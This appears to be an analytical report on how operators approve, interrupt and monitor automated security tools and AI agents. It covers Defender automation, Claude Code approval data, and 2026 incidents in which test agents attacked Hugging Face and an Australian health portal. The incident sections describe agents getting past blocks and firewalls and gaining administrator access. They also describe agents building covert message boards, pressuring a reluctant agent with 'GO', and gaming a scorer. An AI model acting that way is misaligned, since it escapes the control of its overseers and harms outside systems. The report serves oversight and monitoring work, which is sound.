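The three middle settings divide actions by file location. Temporary folders hold files that programs can usually recreate, while core folders hold the operating system, where a wrong removal may stop the computer working. An organisation applies a setting to a group of devices, so it could require approval for everything on the payroll server and allow automatic clean-up on ordinary workstations. This is less flexible than Zeltser's matrix, because folders and device groups are only rough substitutes for kinds of action.

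An organisation that wants the software's analysis but not its unsupervised actions should choose approval for all folders rather than "no automated response". The latter looks more cautious, but according to Microsoft's *Configure automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, it switches off investigation as well as remediation.

Microsoft steers customers towards autonomy. Its *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* recommends full automation, and customers of Defender for Business, a separate edition, cannot change the setting from full automation. CIAOPS notes that full automation has also been the default in Defender for Endpoint for organisations that joined on or after 16 August 2020 and had not defined any device groups. Microsoft's *auto investigation & remediation* announced the same default for customers who had opted into public previews,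 replacing one that required approval for any remediation. An organisation may therefore have a human on the loop because nobody changed the default, without any accountable person having made the decision.

Actions that need approval go to the Action center page. The operator opens the "Pending" tab, selects an item and reads a summary in a side panel. From there the operator can approve or reject the action, open the full investigation or search the organisation's data for more evidence. Microsoft urges prompt answers because the investigation cannot finish until someone decides.

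Operators can approve several actions of the same type at once, according to Microsoft's *The Action center*. This saves time when forty computers have the same infected file. It also makes careless approval easier, since one click may include a payroll program that resembles the infected files. A safer version would group only items with the same evidence and separately list any that affect a server.

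The "History" tab is the log. Its source column shows whether an action came from a person or from automation, and operators can filter and export the entries. Microsoft does not describe the log as recording what the approver saw or how long the request was open, so an investigator would have trouble judging how careful the approver was.

Undo is on the same tab. The operator selects a completed action and reverses it, whether a person or the software carried it out. The documentation lists nine types:

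- isolating a device
- containing a device
- containing a user
- restricting which code may run
- quarantining a file
- removing a registry key (a stored Windows setting)
- stopping a service
- disabling a driver
- removing a scheduled task

Microsoft gives stopping a process as an example of an automated action, but doesn't list it among the actions that can be undone. If the software stops a payroll calculation halfway through, an operator has to restart it and find out which payments it had already made.

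Permissions can also prevent rollback. Microsoft allows only two administrator roles to perform undo operations such as restoring a quarantined file, but a more limited role can approve actions on devices. An analyst on the night shift could therefore approve a mistaken action and be unable to reverse it. An organisation that relies on rollback to justify automation should check that someone with permission to undo actions is on shift.

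### When approval is worth the wait

A team can use rough estimates to decide which actions should wait for review. Let p be the probability that the attack is real and c the harm done by a wrong action. A reviewer catches a share e of wrong actions but takes d minutes to answer, and a real attack does h of harm per minute in the meantime.

If the system acts at once, its expected loss from mistakes is (1 − p)·c. If it asks first, the reviewer lets through only a share 1 − e of the wrong actions, but a real attack continues during the delay. The expected loss is then (1 − p)·(1 − e)·c + p·h·d. Subtracting one from the other shows that asking is better when:

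(1 − p)·e·c > p·h·d

The left side is the expected saving from mistakes the reviewer catches, and the right side is the expected harm from waiting. All inputs in the following comparison are assumed, not measured: p = 0.9, e = 0.8, h = $200 a minute and d = 20 minutes.

| | Workstation | Payroll server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong isolation (c) | $500 | $100,000 |
| Saved by asking | $40 | $8,000 |
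| Lost by waiting | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Better choice | Act | Ask |

The better of the two choices changes at a cost of $45,000. For the workstation, asking the reviewer would be worthwhile only if the answer came within about 13 seconds, which is too little time to check anything. For the server, asking is worthwhile if the answer comes within about 44 minutes.

In the server example, with the other inputs unchanged, asking stops being worthwhile when p exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. At the software's 94% confidence in the payroll example, asking saves $4,800 and loses $3,760, but at 96% it saves $3,200 and loses $3,840. Because a small error in the software's confidence can reverse the decision, a team should compare past confidence scores with actual outcomes before relying on the formula.

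The delay depends on how many other requests are waiting. An analyst who needs three minutes for each can answer twenty an hour. If twenty-five arrive each hour, the backlog grows by five an hour, and after four hours a new request waits an hour behind twenty others. With d = 60, waiting costs $10,800, and requiring approval is no longer worthwhile even for the payroll server. Letting the system isolate workstations without approval therefore helps protect the server, because the analyst can reach the request about it sooner. Putting requests for costly actions at the top of the queue would also help.

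Good rollback lowers the other side of the inequality, the amount saved by asking first. If somebody can detect a wrong isolation and reconnect the server quickly enough to cut the cost of the mistake from $100,000 to $20,000, asking saves only $1,600 and the system should act without asking. This calculation puts Zeltser's argument for reversible actions in financial terms.

The formula leaves out the chance that a reviewer refuses a correct action. Suppose the reviewer refuses 2% of isolations during real attacks, and each refusal lets the intruder do another $500,000 of damage. That adds 0.9 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $9,000 to the expected cost of asking, enough to reverse the result for the server. The formula also assumes constant harm per minute, although an intruder may do nothing for half an hour and then copy the whole database in two minutes. It ignores the reviewer's wages and the possibility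 that an attacker has forged the evidence behind p. It compares only two choices, when the best response might be a password reset or a short isolation that ends unless the analyst extends it.

### The dispute over approval speed

Ibrahim (2026), a vice-president at the security company Exabeam, writes that some vendors promise AI that detects and neutralises attacks without human intervention. The main argument for removing human approval is speed. Mohsin and colleagues say that attacks often outpace human response times, and the security architect describes ransomware breaking out within an hour. That leaves time for a twenty-minute approval, but not for a request that waits until the morning shift.

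Ibrahim calls the fully autonomous security operations centre fundamentally flawed and wants people and software to work closely together. He has a commercial interest, as do the vendors he criticises. The security chiefs in Roch's study had less commercial interest, and they did not all agree. One chief information security officer thought automated solutions were generally more reliable than people. The head of security who would "never trust" thought a human should decide whether a drastic action makes sense in its context and take responsibility for it.

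This defence of approval holds even if the reviewer is slow. A manager has to explain to the board, and perhaps a regulator, why the payroll server went down, and "the software was 94% sure" is a poor answer if nobody had agreed to let it act at 94%. Zeltser's matrix also provides accountability, because someone authorises the action in advance and answers for it. That should satisfy a chief who wants someone to be responsible, but not one who thinks the decision needs knowledge the software lacks, such as the date of payday.

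Most security operations centres still seem to require human approval before AI acts. In a survey of security professionals by Darktrace, which sells automated response software, 70% said the AI in their centre could act with human approval, 14% said it could take some remedial actions independently, and 13% said it only made recommendations. Executives were somewhat more likely to report high autonomy, at 18%, so some of them may not know what their systems are allowed to do.

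Survey respondents had to choose one level for the whole centre. A team that isolates laptops automatically but asks before isolating servers could reasonably have chosen either of the top two answers, so the 70% doesn't show how many teams require approval for everything. Much of the dispute also assumes a single level, although on the assumed figures above, the advocates of speed are right about the workstation and the security chiefs are right about the payroll server.

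Neither side's argument covers an agent that wrongly does nothing. Elastic's *The future of governing AI agents* gives the example of an agent that dismisses every alert as a false alarm. Such an agent never proposes a risky action, so it never triggers an approval request, and the analyst sees an empty queue while an intruder copies files.

To catch this failure, somebody has to examine alerts the agent closed. Suppose it closes 2,000 alerts a week and 20 of them are real attacks. An analyst who checks 100 at random has about a 64% chance of picking at least one of the 20, and still has to recognise it. Planting a few harmless test attacks each week would be a more direct check, because the team knows in advance which alerts the agent should not close.

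## Language-model agents: how people prompt, approve and interrupt them

Operators direct a language-model agent mostly by typing to it. An instruction such as "Find out how the intruder got in" doesn't specify which machines the agent may log in to or when it should stop, so the agent has to fill in those details. Many agents also ask for approval in the chat, and operators use it to redirect them. The evidence on these habits comes from a hacking contest, incident reports and ordinary programming, not from operators supervising an agent on a live network.

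### A 24-hour hacking contest

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a capture-the-flag contest on a university campus. In such a contest, teams score by getting past each problem's security to find and submit a secret string, the flag. This contest had 17 new problems worth 7,700 points in total, and 95 people competed for 24 hours. The 41 who joined the study were mostly undergraduates, and 17 of them had never entered a contest of this kind.

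Participants could use CTFriend, a chat assistant the researchers built on Claude models. It logged every message and suggested commands, which participants typically ran on their own computers before pasting the output back into the chat. Participants also submitted the flags themselves, so a human was formally in the loop for most of the work.

Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, and about 60% expected to refine answers with it. In practice, they most often pasted in the whole problem with an instruction such as "solve this". This kind of delegation had a prevalence of 38% in the logs, compared with an average of 16% for refining answers, seeking confirmation and rejecting suggestions. One researcher classified all the messages, so the log figures depend on one person's judgement.

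Most participants had also said they preferred to understand a command before running it. But the median time between a suggested command and the participant's reply with its output was 23 seconds, and participants rejected less than 1% of suggestions after review. The person who wrote the problems examined some of the logs and thought participants were merely passing text between the model and the computer.

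Weaker teams delegated larger tasks as the contest went on. A participant who began by asking for a particular command would later ask, "What should I try next?" Stronger teams handed over whole problems early to collect the easy points, then split the harder problems into smaller tasks.

### Why prompting became a bottleneck

The model received only what participants typed or pasted. One high-scoring team told it that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, which helped steer it towards a plausible approach. A lower-scoring team pasted output with much less context. On hard problems, participants with little security knowledge often left out something important at the start and then spent a long time on an idea that could not work.

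Participants with more experience of using AI on security problems succeeded in 62% of their tasks with a known outcome, compared with 27% for the less experienced. Novices' logs also contained 91% of the cases in which the model's safety restrictions hindered the work, such as refusing a request for a target's social security number. Prompting probably explains only part of the gap, because the experienced users may also have known more about security. One participant with no security knowledge achieved the second-highest score among people who started from zero by asking questions and using the answers to set the next task.

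The weakest teams often resubmitted the same problem, hoping for a better answer. Tang and colleagues compare this to playing a slot machine and argue that it rarely worked. They support this with a figure of 13%, which they call the success rate in the main text but define in the appendix as the share of cases that ended in failure.

An interface could reduce the bottleneck by asking for the missing context before the agent starts. For the payroll server, the analyst might write, "A colleague may have moved a backup job tonight. Read any log, but change nothing." Chat is a good way to give context like the first sentence. The interface should turn the limit in the second sentence into a permission that blocks changes, so that enforcing it does not depend on how the model interprets the sentence. It should also show the analyst that the permission is in place.

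### How an autonomous agent came second

Tang and colleagues also gave the 17 problems to four autonomous agents, each running on three Claude models that participants could use through CTFriend. The table shows how many problems they solved.

| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
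| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,900 points, and only one human team did better. The agent's model fees were about $95. The paper gives its running time as roughly four hours, but the average times for each type of problem add up to nearly 15 hours. Both figures are well under the 24 hours the human teams had.

Tang and colleagues argue that autonomous agents did well because they wrote their own prompts and chose their own tools, which bypassed the human bottleneck. The table suggests the tools mattered at least as much as the prompts. The Cybench agent used the same Sonnet model and also directed itself, but solved only three problems. The NYU and Cybench agents had to work through custom or fixed tools, whereas the two leaders could type commands into a terminal and install whatever they needed. CTFriend's users had to copy commands and output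 back and forth by hand. A fairer test of human direction would have given them an assistant that could run commands itself.

The proprietary agent's developers later returned to the five problems it had failed, using an interface that let them watch its progress and step in. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700, above every human team. On one of these, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine with no display. A person told it to study the code instead, gave it a word list that a firewall had stopped it from downloading, and later prompted it to look at more of the code. The agent did the rest of the work itself. This suggests that an agent may need only a little help, but nobody gave it the same number of extra attempts without help, so some of the improvement could be luck.

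The blocked download also shows why contest results are weak evidence about safe supervision. Getting past the firewall earned points in the contest, but on a company network somebody may have set that block on purpose, and a helper who wants to finish the task could defeat it in the same way. A contest participant who runs a bad command usually loses only some time, so it may be sensible to run commands after a quick glance. An analyst who did the same on the payroll server could stop the payroll run. The contest score doesn't fall if a command damages a test machine or leaves no record, and it doesn't measure whether anyone would have noticed a harmful command or stopped it in time.

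### What Google's analysts had to correct

Language models also write text for operators and their managers to rely on. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could write the final summary of a security incident, which goes to affected staff, auditors and lawyers. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the investigators' notes from 50 closed investigations at Google, ten each of five common types. Eighteen of Google's security analysts took part, 12 with more than ten years of experience.

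In the first experiment, analysts read the notes and compared the model's summary with the one a colleague had written at the time. They preferred the colleague's in 128 of 211 comparisons, or 61%. They said the model had left out important details in 35% of comparisons and had made factual errors in 42%. They criticised the accuracy of the colleague's summary in 4%.

Some of the errors could have affected what people did next. One summary implied that security software had blocked malware before it ran, although the malware's first stage had run. A manager who read that might not check the machine. Another summary stated that a project's owner was working to improve security, which the notes did not say, so a manager might assume that somebody was already fixing the problem.

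The prompt may have caused some of the omissions. In it, Google's response team told the model to write two or three sentences suitable for a junior colleague and to avoid technical words, but the analysts then marked summaries down for missing technical details. The team had refined the prompt over several versions, so professionals as well as students in a contest struggle to tell a model what they want.

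In the second experiment, analysts corrected 75 of the model's drafts. They fixed factual errors in 59% of the drafts and changed a median of 27% of the text. They took an average of 250 seconds per draft, compared with 310 seconds for a summary written from scratch, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). They found editing easier than writing from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%.

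Two other analysts then compared the corrected drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the corrected drafts 77% of the time. This result probably overstates how much the model helped, because the analysts in the study knew that researchers would examine their work, while the originals came from ordinary working days. Kramer and colleagues had also collected summaries that analysts wrote from scratch during the study, which would have been a better comparison. The preference rate also doesn't measure how many of the model's errors remained after editing.

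Newer models may well make fewer errors, but a reviewer still has to compare the summary with the notes to find them. One analyst valued writing summaries because it forced a check that the investigation had followed every lead. A team that starts from a finished draft may save effort but lose that check. Linking each claim in the summary to a note, as an interface should do with generated explanations, would at least make errors easier to find.

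### What approval and interruption rates measure

The largest body of data on step-by-step approval comes from programmers who use Claude Code outside any contest. By default, Claude Code used to ask before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented.

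An approval rate doesn't show whether people review requests carefully. If one request in a hundred deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, which is more than these users did. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them more closely, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because it is dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

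Anthropic also gave the same commands to its "auto mode" classifier, a model that checks proposed actions, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so adding human review to the classifier would have raised the total to 943, an increase of about half a percentage point.

The testers worked on an artificial project with nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the blogger Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests wear people down, but points to the 11% of commands that the classifier would have let through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode withstood every prompt injection in an outside test.

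Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the tool around ten times. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

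Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But people who approve each step can redirect the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up. People most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was that Claude was about to do something dangerous. The data are therefore better evidence of how people steer an agent than of how well they protect themselves from it.

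A security team should be careful about applying any of these rates to its own operators. The programmers chose the task, usually know the project, and can test the result and restore an earlier version of a file. The night analyst did not ask for the payroll server to be isolated and may know little about payroll, and the isolation takes effect at once. But analysts know that somebody may be trying to deceive them. The decline over a session is the finding most likely to carry over, because a night shift can also contain a long run of harmless requests. A team could check this by planting fake requests early and late in a shift.

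### Three ways of granting permission

Suppose an agent investigating the payroll intrusion takes 400 actions. It only reads logs in 380 of them, and it runs programs or changes something in the other 20. The operator could supervise it in three ways.

| Method | What the operator handles | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 400 requests | The few important requests look like all the others |
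| Standing permission to read logs | 20 requests | The permission may allow more than the operator intended |
| Escalate unusual actions only | A few requests, depending on the filter | The filter may treat a harmful action as ordinary |

Approving every action would take the operator about 33 minutes at five seconds per request, which leaves no time to investigate any of them. A standing permission to read logs removes 95% of the requests, and the operator still approves every change.

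Standing permissions tend to grow too broad, however. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed any command. Another 43% had rules such as permission to run any Python program, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Naming a tool in a rule does little to limit the harm the tool can do, so on a network the rule should set a scope, such as "read logs on the finance machines".

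Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier behind the third method. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. The classifier examines most other actions, including shell commands. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks the user how to proceed.

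In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which would mean one or two in an investigation of 400 actions. It let through 17% of the real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 such cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Vague instructions can therefore cause errors by both the agent and the classifier. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a set of code changes does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

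The design would need changes for network defence. When the software detects the logins at 2:10 a.m., nobody has typed a request, so the classifier would have to compare the proposed isolation with the written limits that the head of security approved. The classifier also doesn't receive the output of the agent's tools. This protects it from instructions planted in a log, but it means the classifier can only judge whether the agent is allowed to isolate the server, not whether the evidence justifies it. The interface should also show the operator each blocked action and what the agent tried next, because the next action may be a safer alternative or a way around the block.

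Some users already combine the methods. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks every action when Claude works on live infrastructure. An engineering manager at Garner Health stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Anthropic selected these customers to promote the product, but their choices resemble the action-by-action settings that security teams use.

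Anthropic, too, recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, but the advice still makes sense if people read a few important requests more carefully than hundreds of routine ones. The rejection rate for plans suggests they might, but doesn't establish it. Whether the review is worth the delay also depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

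### Interrupting and redirecting an agent

Cybersecurity AI (CAI) is an open-source framework for building agents that test and defend networks. *CAI Fluency*, a user guide by Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues (2025), describes the cycle that CAI agents repeat. The model reasons about the next step and chooses an action, a tool carries out the action and returns the result, and the cycle starts again. The operator can redirect the agent by adding guidance to the conversation, which the model takes into account in the next cycle.

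The guide defines the human in the loop as the person who provides prompts, guidance and the final judgement on the agent's findings. This is looser than approving each action, because the agent may have scanned or broken into a machine before anyone judges what it found. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues place CAI at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, where the system can plan, scan, exploit and repair by itself. They also call it semi-autonomous, but an operator can't tell from either label when the agent will wait.

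Suppose a CAI agent is testing a company's web servers, and the operator notices that the agent's next target belongs to a supplier. The operator interrupts and types, "Leave the supplier's machines alone and go back to the login page." The agent can keep what it has learned about the login page, which it might lose if the operator started a new run instead.

The message may still arrive too late to stop a scan of the supplier that has already begun. The scanning program is separate from the language model and may keep running while the model processes its new instruction. The interrupt control therefore has to end that program too, and the screen should confirm that it has stopped. The interface should remove the supplier's addresses from the agent's permissions at the same time, because the new instruction is only text in a long conversation and the model may fail to follow it an hour later.

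CAI records its agents' steps with Phoenix, an open-source tracing tool. An investigator reconstructing an interruption would need the operator's message, the command that was running when it arrived, and the time the command actually ended. To interrupt an agent, the operator has to be watching at the right moment, which is realistic for one agent but not for hundreds of unattended ones.

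## The 2026 test incidents: when operators learned what their agents had done

Operators need to know that an agent has gone wrong before they can interrupt it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI found out nine days after the attack began, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Australian government found out after 84 days that another OpenAI agent had entered one of its websites. Both incidents happened during internal tests, and nobody had told the agents to attack anyone outside the tests.

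### From action to disclosure

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI found out | 20 July | 11 August |
| The victim found out | By 16 July, through its own monitoring | 10 September, by email from OpenAI |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September by the government |
| What people stopped | Hugging Face removed the agents from its systems; OpenAI halted the tests from 19 July | Nothing at the time, because nobody knew |

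Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the detection to a combination of signals, and describes software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. By the time Hugging Face detected the attack, the agents had spread through several groups of its machines over a weekend. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but it didn't know whose agents they were.

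On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert drew OpenAI's attention to agents misbehaving in its own research systems. OpenAI staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The team did discover the activity in OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI's technical report describes that activity as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the alert would not have gone off, and OpenAI might have learned of the attack much later.

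In the Australian case, the agent was looking up public spending on medicine. The Medicare portal, which publishes statistics on the national health insurance scheme, blocked some of its requests, but the agent got in anyway. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is also investigating why its systems failed to detect the intrusion.

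OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its models' past activity after the Hugging Face attack. It then took 30 days to tell the Australian government, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI sent the email to a mailbox for reports of security flaws. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, took another five days to alert the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes further delays in Canberra, based on emails and texts.

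Better monitoring could have shortened only the first 54 of the 84 days. The other 30 passed after OpenAI knew what had happened, so shortening them would require a rule about whom to tell and by when.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also committed breaches during tests, the earliest in April. The public therefore learned of that breach between 13 and 17 weeks after it happened.

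Agents also act outside their scope in much smaller tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. An operator who reviewed ten of the 122 runs at random would have about a 59% chance of picking at least one that contained an unsanctioned action.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before July. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it on a shared internal service that supplies software packages. Other agents found notes like this and began to reply, which turned the service into a message board. Late that month an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

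On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the same service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it down. Responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator control. The responders repaired the flaws they found and let the tests resume on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders of the response did not know at the time that the message board existed.

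Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. The 27 June alert is the clearer example of a failure to act, because the responders had correctly worked out what was happening. More sensors would not have changed their decision, but an incident screen that listed earlier reports about the same service might have. It would have shown the responders in June that another team had seen the same behaviour in May, and shown the leaders in July that this was the third report and not just an outage.

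The restart on 7 July also needed evidence that the agents would stop looking for new routes. Repairing the service closed the routes they had used but did not provide that evidence, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

### More than anyone could read

The test, ExploitGym, asks each agent to break into a program through one particular flaw, and many of its tasks were impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, all supposed to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 of them used the new board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by the end of 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, and took no payment from OpenAI.

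About 63,000 of the entries were messages, which the agents posted over roughly 125 hours at a rate of about one every seven seconds, day and night. The main obstacle to reading them was that nobody was looking at the board. A few people working in shifts could have skimmed the messages, although many were long strings of capitals and private abbreviations.

Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the average was only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, reading them all within 125 hours would have taken about 540 people working around the clock at four words a second.

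As the target of the attack, Hugging Face had a similar problem. Schneier (2026) notes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that its investigators recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. Thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Language models helped Hugging Face reconstruct the events in hours, a task it says would usually take days.

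Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they refused to process the log of attack commands because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator's log from an attacker's request. It then switched to an open model running on its own machines. Any team that plans to rely on AI summaries should check beforehand that its model will process such a log.

### Summaries across agents

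Wijk and colleagues also delegated most of their reading to AI, and their experience is a warning to anyone who plans to show operators generated summaries. Over six days they used about $400,000 of computing credit, and their analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. The agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and the agents' reports often failed to highlight the most important findings. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make their summaries too charitable.

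GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the analysis, was also one of the two models behind the attack. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. An operator could reduce this risk by using a different model to write the summaries, though the two models may still miss the same things.

About 7% of the transcripts also contained results that agents had altered in small experiments meant to fool the test's automatic scorer. Even an accurate summary of such a transcript would repeat the altered results, which is another reason to take an action record's outcomes from other machines.

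Operators still needed summaries, but the transcripts revealed motives that the agents' actions alone did not. Hugging Face inferred from the attack that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many already had an answer but thought the scorer would reject it. An operator who knew only the first explanation might have moved the answers somewhere safer and expected the attack to end.

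Much of the information an operator needed on 11 July did not require a generated summary. A program can count agents and destinations without interpreting the agents' reasoning, and an overview could show these counts beside the test's limits.

| Measure | Limit for the test | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agents using a shared message board | 0 | 533 |
| Outside companies whose machines agents were controlling | 0 | At least 1 |
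| Share of messages about attacking an outside company | 0% | About 60% |

The first two rows need only reliable logs, but the last needs a model to classify the messages. The first row would already have been alarming on the evening of 8 July, when more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours.

### Showing the limits of the scope

To work, a display of this kind would have had to treat any file that one agent wrote and another read as a possible message. The agents communicated through a service intended for software packages, so a display that counted only messages in the official collaboration tool would have shown zero throughout.

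The scope for the agent in Australia could have been a single line, such as "read public statistics". TechRadar reports that the agent wrote files to an internal server. A person can see that writing files is outside that scope without understanding how the agent reached the server. The interface could therefore compare each action with the permitted kinds of action and show the first mismatch, even if the website is on the list of permitted destinations.

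The scope also has to be clear to the agents. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and declined to join it, while others recognised this and carried on. In one case, an agent stopped on the grounds that it should not harm a real system. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the post as authorisation and continued.

To prevent this, approval should come through a channel that only the operator can use, so software can reject a "GO" from anybody else. Agents should also be able to tell the operator when they think they are being drawn outside their scope. OpenAI says it is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and to ask for clarification or stop when a task is impossible.

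### Alerts on sequences of actions

A single action often looks innocent. Suppose that one run in a thousand has left its scope, and that three signals are each ten times as common in such runs as in ordinary ones: a refused connection, use of an unfamiliar account, and a file written to an outside server. If the signals are independent, a monitor can multiply them:

odds after the signals = odds before × 10 × 10 × 10

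The odds that the run has left its scope start at 1 to 999. One signal raises them to 10 to 999, or about a 1% chance, which is too low to justify waking anyone. All three signals raise them to 1,000 to 999, or about 50%. If one faulty network setting causes all three signals, they are not independent, and the monitor's estimate will be far too high.

The calculation also fails when agents cooperate. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent found credentials and posted them, and others used them. If three agents each produce one of the signals, a monitor that scores every agent separately never gets above 1%. The monitor has to connect agents through what they share, such as an account, a file or an outside address. This produces more false alarms, because thousands of harmless agents may share the same things.

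The order of events can also be informative. Refused requests and file reads are both common, but a refusal followed by access to the same site through another route is much rarer, and it is the pattern the Australian prime minister described in the Medicare case. A monitor needs an accurate time for every action to detect order across many agents. The transcripts in the Hugging Face case gave only approximate start and end times, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the rest.

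OpenAI has announced monitors that examine an agent's reasoning, tool use and sequences of activity. It now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. No such monitor was running during the tests that led to the July attack. The best practical evidence that combining weak signals works is that Hugging Face detected a real attack this way, although only after the agents had spread.

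### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI aims for its new monitors to notify researchers and security staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts page people at any hour. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. Hugging Face announced a similar change to its alerting, so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

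The new rule requires staff to pause a test after a severe alert unless they can show that the alert is false. On 27 June the staff asked whether they had to stop the test and decided that they did not. Because the alert was true, they could not have shown it to be false, so the rule would have required a pause two weeks before the attack if the monitor rated the alert as severe.

It is still slow compared with the agents. If the notification and the decision each take 30 minutes, agents posting at July's average rate would exchange about 500 more messages before the pause. False alarms could also wear the responders down. If a monitor wrongly flags one agent in a thousand each day, 20,000 agents would produce 20 false alarms a day, and clearing them at half an hour each would take ten hours. That workload would give the team a strong incentive to rate fewer alerts as severe.

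### One control to stop a whole group

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI needed ten days to stop everything connected with the incident.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or removed |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs then in progress |
| 20 July | Blocked the test from running at all; removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created; closed 311 storage areas they had used for messages |
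| 23 July | Reported that all work using the model family was shut down |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found and shut down one more version of the model |

An operator with a separate stop button for each agent could not have kept up. Stopping every agent in one test or on one model would not have been enough either, because on 19 July, agents running on a different model in a separate test used material that the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access.

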